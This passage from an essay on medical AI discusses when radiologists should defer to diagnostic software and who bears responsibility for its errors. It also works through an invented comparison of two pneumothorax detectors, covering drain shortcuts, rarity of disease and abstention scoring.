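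Whether it does depends on which cases the radiologist overrides. Suppose she and a program read the same 1,000 films. For 200 of them, only she has seen an earlier film that settles the diagnosis.

| | Program right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| 200 films with a decisive earlier film | 120 | 190 |
| 800 other films | 760 | 600 |
| Total | 880 | 790 |

If the radiologist always follows the program, 880 of the diagnoses will be right. If she overrides it only on the 200 films where she has information the program lacks, 950 will be right. But if she overrides it on 200 of the ordinary films, where she is right 75% of the time and the program 95%, she loses about 40 correct diagnoses.

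Lange's own view fits these numbers. He would have the doctor defer to a reliable program unless one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the area where the program has been validated
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- an equally reliable authority disagrees
- the doctor has reasons that the program probably did not take into account.

She can recognise the last condition without any explanation from the program, as long as she knows what information it received. A vendor that can't explain a network's reasoning can still state that the network receives only one film and no history. But the list doesn't help her when a film looks wrong and she can't say why, because she can't tell whether the program has already responded to the same thing.

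### Who answers for a mistake

Stuart Dreyfus thought that learners become experts by caring about how their decisions turn out. In a paper on medical expertise, Dreyfus and Dreyfus claim that the best way to avoid mistakes is to take responsibility for them when they happen, rather than try to prevent them with foolproof rules. They worry that bureaucratic societies will weaken expertise by relying too much on rules and calculation. This is doubtful as general safety advice, since checklists do prevent some errors. But software does lack the concern for outcomes that they describe. A program doesn't feel responsible for a missed cancer, and a network with fixed weights will miss it again if it reads the same scan.

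In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley concludes that we can rely on AI but can't trust it. He contrasts a burglar, who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine on Monday as she has for the past month, with a patient who trusts the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. When we trust someone, we expect their goodwill and place them under an obligation, whereas the homeowner owes the burglar nothing. Hatherley notes that when an AI system makes a fatal error, we blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital, because blaming the system would make no sense.

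Some critics also argue that nobody can fairly be blamed, since the doctor could not have understood the system. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already use MRI scanners whose workings they don't fully understand, and we hold them responsible because they have enough control over the machine. The comparison is fair for a tool that marks a suspicious spot on a film that the radiologist also reads. It is less fair when the radiologist has no way of judging whether an alert is right. People will question her for overruling a more accurate reader if she ignores a correct alert, or for not thinking for herself if she follows a wrong one.

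A radiologist's control over a case depends on the software's role. In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, but the software determined which women got a second reader. A radiologist who misses a cancer on a mammogram she reads alone is responsible for her reading, but the choice to have only one reader belongs to whoever set the software's threshold. When software clears a film by itself, no radiologist has any control over the case, so responsibility has to lie with the hospital that adopted the arrangement and the vendor that supplied the software. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) find a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

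A person's responsibility need not shrink when others share it. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who hand part of their thinking to AI implants or similar enhancements remain as responsible as before for mistakes in the finished work, and that the group that designed the technology may sometimes share the responsibility. The same reasoning applies to a radiologist who signs a report that software drafted, provided that she had time to check it.

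The Dreyfuses' idea of responsibility includes more than blame and compensation, because they thought people also learn from remorse. Suppose a program clears a film in March and the patient turns out to have lung cancer in December. The program cannot find this out by itself, and the radiologists never saw the film, so they have no judgement to reconsider. A human team that missed the cancer might have discussed it. To learn from the case, the hospital has to give someone the job of tracing cleared patients who later fall ill and sharing their films with its radiologists and the vendor. That person also needs the power to switch the program off.

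## Two systems with the same score, assessed step by step

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two programs, A and B, that detect pneumothorax, or air around the lung. The example and its figures are invented. The hospital runs both programs on the same 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of which show a pneumothorax. Each program finds 180 of the 200 and clears 720 of the other 800, so both have 90% sensitivity, specificity and accuracy.

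### Films with and without a drain

The assessor first asks a radiologist to mark which of the 200 diseased films already show a chest drain, the usual treatment. The radiologist marks 160, or 80%. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports the same proportion in the public test set where a network did much worse on films without drains.

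| Diseased films | A finds | B finds |
|---|---|---|
| 160 with a drain | 145 (91%) | 158 (99%) |
| 40 without a drain | 35 (88%) | 22 (55%) |
| All 200 | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |

Forty films is a small sample, but the gap is probably not due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on the untreated patients is about 74–95% for A and 40–69% for B.

B flags 55% of the untreated patients and only 10% of the healthy ones, so it must respond to some sign of the air itself. But it also relies heavily on the drain, which is a shortcut. Calling B a novice would still be a mistake, because a novice with a rule about drains would stop looking for them if told that no patient had been treated yet.

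A's result could come from a system at almost any stage. A may have learned to spot the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. That line is a single situational aspect, which an advanced beginner can recognize.

The drain films may also exaggerate B's advantage over A. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some public chest X-ray labels count films taken after treatment as diseased, which affects how to interpret sensitivity. Suppose the drain has already re-expanded the lung in 10 of the 160 films, and that A clears all ten and B flags them all. The benchmark then marks A wrong and B right on all ten, although A read them correctly. On the 150 films that do show a pneumothorax, A's sensitivity rises from 91% to 97%, while B's stays at 99%.

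### The emergency department

The hospital now tries both programs on 1,000 patients in its emergency department, 40 of whom have an untreated pneumothorax. If both programs keep their specificity of 90%, each raises 96 false alarms among the other 960 patients.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients found, out of 40 | 35 | 22 |
| Patients missed | 5 | 18 |
| False alarms | 96 | 96 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 27% (35 of 131) | 19% (22 of 118) |
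| Accuracy | 89.9% | 88.6% |

The programs have nearly the same accuracy because the disease is so rare, but the 13 extra patients that B misses matter a great deal. According to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a patient sent home from the emergency department with an unnoticed pneumothorax can quickly develop a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure and the circulation may fail.

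On the benchmark, 69% of each program's alarms were right. The share falls for both programs mainly because the disease is rarer here, at 4% of patients instead of 20%. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* describes the same problem in a commercial program tested where 2% of patients had a pneumothorax. Its sensitivity was 70% and its specificity 95%, and only 23% of its alarms were right. The radiologists' written reports had the same sensitivity, but 78% of their positive findings were right. A's 27% is therefore not evidence of brittle pattern matching, though radiologists might do much better.

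The fixed specificity is a simplification, because drains can cause false alarms as well as correct ones. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested CheXNet, a well-known public classifier. Its developers had published an AUC of 0.889 for pneumothorax. On emergency films without tubes, its AUC was 0.719, compared with 0.964 for the combined ratings of three radiology residents. On a second set of films, taken with patients lying down, its AUC for distinguishing untreated pneumothorax patients from healthy patients with chest tubes was between 0.48 and 0.59, close to guessing.

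B could have the same fault. Suppose 50 of the 800 healthy benchmark films showed drains, and B flagged 45 of those but only 35 of the other 750. At its rate for films without drains, B would raise about 45 false alarms in the emergency department, where no healthy patient has a drain. Then 33% of its alarms (22 of 67) would be correct, compared with 27% for A, but B would still miss 18 of the 40 patients. A hospital that compared the programs only by the percentage of correct alarms would choose the wrong one.

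This step reveals little about which stage either program has reached. Both found as many patients as the 40 untreated benchmark films predicted, so the new setting has shown the harm from B's shortcut but no further weakness. The prediction could easily have been wrong. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* acknowledges that its test group probably had more severe cases than usual, because it included only patients who had also had a CT scan. If A's benchmark had the same bias, A could have missed more small pneumothoraces in the emergency department than predicted. Even that would not have ruled out expertise, since Rousse and Dreyfus expect experts to do worse for a while in unfamiliar conditions.

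### A hundred unfamiliar cases

Next, the assessor collects 100 cases unlike those in either program's training data, such as chests altered by surgery and lungs with large air-filled cysts. Each program may answer or hand the case to a radiologist. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and a handover scores zero. This is a simpler version of RadLE 2.0's scoring.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
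| Right | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong | 6 | 28 |
| Handed over | 30 | 2 |
| Right, as a share of cases answered | 91% | 71% |
| Points | 58 | 42 |

B has higher raw accuracy, 70% against 64%, but a lower score. The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which someone has to choose. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, a program gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, the threshold is one half. Spain's entrance exam for specialist training gives three points for a right answer and takes away one for a wrong one, according to *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), so *k* is a third and candidates should answer whenever their chance of being right is above a quarter.

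A's score is 64 − 6*k* and B's is 70 − 28*k*, so B wins only if *k* is below about 0.27. Under the Spanish rule, A leads by 62 points to 60.7. If the hospital thinks a wrong diagnosis does four times as much harm as a right one does good, A scores 40 and B scores −42.

The score does not show whether A chose the right cases to hand over. The assessor can test this by making A answer those 30 cases as well. If A gets 27 right, it is about as accurate on them as on the cases it kept, so choosing cases at random would have worked about as well. If it gets only 12 right, the 30 cases contained 18 of the 24 errors it would have made had it answered every case.

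The gap between the programs could also come from the confidence threshold each vendor sets for handing over a case, and B's vendor may have chosen badly. If the assessor made B hand over its 30 least confident cases, and these included 20 of its 28 errors, B would get 62 right and 8 wrong, for 54 points, close to A's 58. That would mean B's confidence levels already separated its doubtful answers from its sound ones nearly as well as A's did.

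A's handovers look like an expert's recognition that a case is not normal. Rousse and Dreyfus trace the expert's unease to past situations in which a detail that seemed marginal turned out to matter. But a novice could hand over the same 30 cases by following a rule such as "pass on any film from a scanner that isn't on the list". To tell the two apart, the assessor can add ordinary films from an unlisted scanner and odd cases from a listed one. A program that hands over the ordinary films and keeps the odd cases is following something like the rule. B's 28 wrong answers resemble those of a competent performer who sticks to a plan that no longer fits, though a badly chosen setting would also produce them.

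### What a careful validation would include anyway

The first two steps do not need the Dreyfus model. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks developers for results by subgroup, test data that generally come from sites not used in development, and patients who represent the population the device is intended for. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Its examples of what to check include the severity and subtype of the disease and patients' other illnesses, but not whether treatment has begun, so a developer could check them all without separating films that show a drain from films that don't.

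The arithmetic is also routine. *LLM evaluation for thyroid nodule assessment* reports confidence intervals, results by subgroup, and the share of positive results that would be correct if 5%, 10% or 15% of nodules were cancerous, without using any theory of expertise.

Finding the right split is harder, and a standard one, such as by sex, can mislead. Suppose 90% of the men with a pneumothorax in a test set have a drain, and 65% of the women. With the sensitivities above, B would find 94% of the men's cases and 83% of the women's, although it treats men's and women's films the same way. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports a case in which a classifier's performance differed significantly between men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the films by drain.

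An assessor who has never thought of drains might still find them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a program group pneumothorax films by how the network represented them internally, without telling it about drains. One group with many errors had drains in 17% of its films, while one with few errors had them in 84%. A radiologist comparing the two groups would probably notice the difference. The method did not separate subgroups well in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, so it can't replace a radiologist who knows what to look for.

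There is another reason to test handovers besides the Dreyfus model. The Decoder connects RadLE 2.0 with the argument that developers train models to guess as long as benchmarks reward only accuracy.

The Dreyfus model predicts that experts behave differently in normal and unusual cases, so A's 30 handovers in 100 unfamiliar cases are weak evidence of expertise until the assessor has offered A the same option on ordinary films. If A also hands over 30% of those, it is merely cautious. The FDA's list and the RadLE score would not have suggested this comparison by themselves.

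The whole-case test also follows from the Dreyfus model, but neither program can take it because each receives only a single film. An earlier film, for example, might show that a dark area is an old air-filled cyst and not a new pneumothorax.

### Why A may still not be an expert

A has passed a test for one shortcut. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists other causes of false pneumothorax reports by AI programs, including skin folds, rib edges, the border of the heart and gas in the stomach. The assessor has not yet checked what caused A's 80 false alarms on the benchmark. If 70 of them were skin folds, A would be flagging almost any long, thin line near the chest wall, and its good results on untreated patients would depend less on recognising a collapsed lung than they seem to.

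There may be cues that nobody has listed. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting test films by recorded attributes, such as age or sex, can't reveal failures that depend on unrecorded properties of the image. Software that looks for unusual images can also miss small changes in how a scanner produces them. System A might depend on such a property, and results from the emergency department would not have revealed this if the scanner there was similar to the one used for the benchmark.

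The assessor also needs radiologists' results on the same films to tell whether A's 64 right answers on unfamiliar cases are poor or excellent. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Tzur Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals got only about 37% of difficult X-ray cases right while remaining very confident. Readers who got 37 of the assessor's 100 cases right and never handed one over would score 37 − 63 = −26 points. A might then be better at handing over cases beyond its ability than the people it is supposed to help. If the hospital's radiologists scored 85, A's 30 handovers would look more like a lack of skill.

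Even a good comparison would not place A at a stage, because the proficient and expert stages differ in how the performer decides what to do, and A only flags films. Whether A could be an expert even at the single task of finding untreated pneumothorax depends partly on whether expertise requires understanding or only reliable performance.
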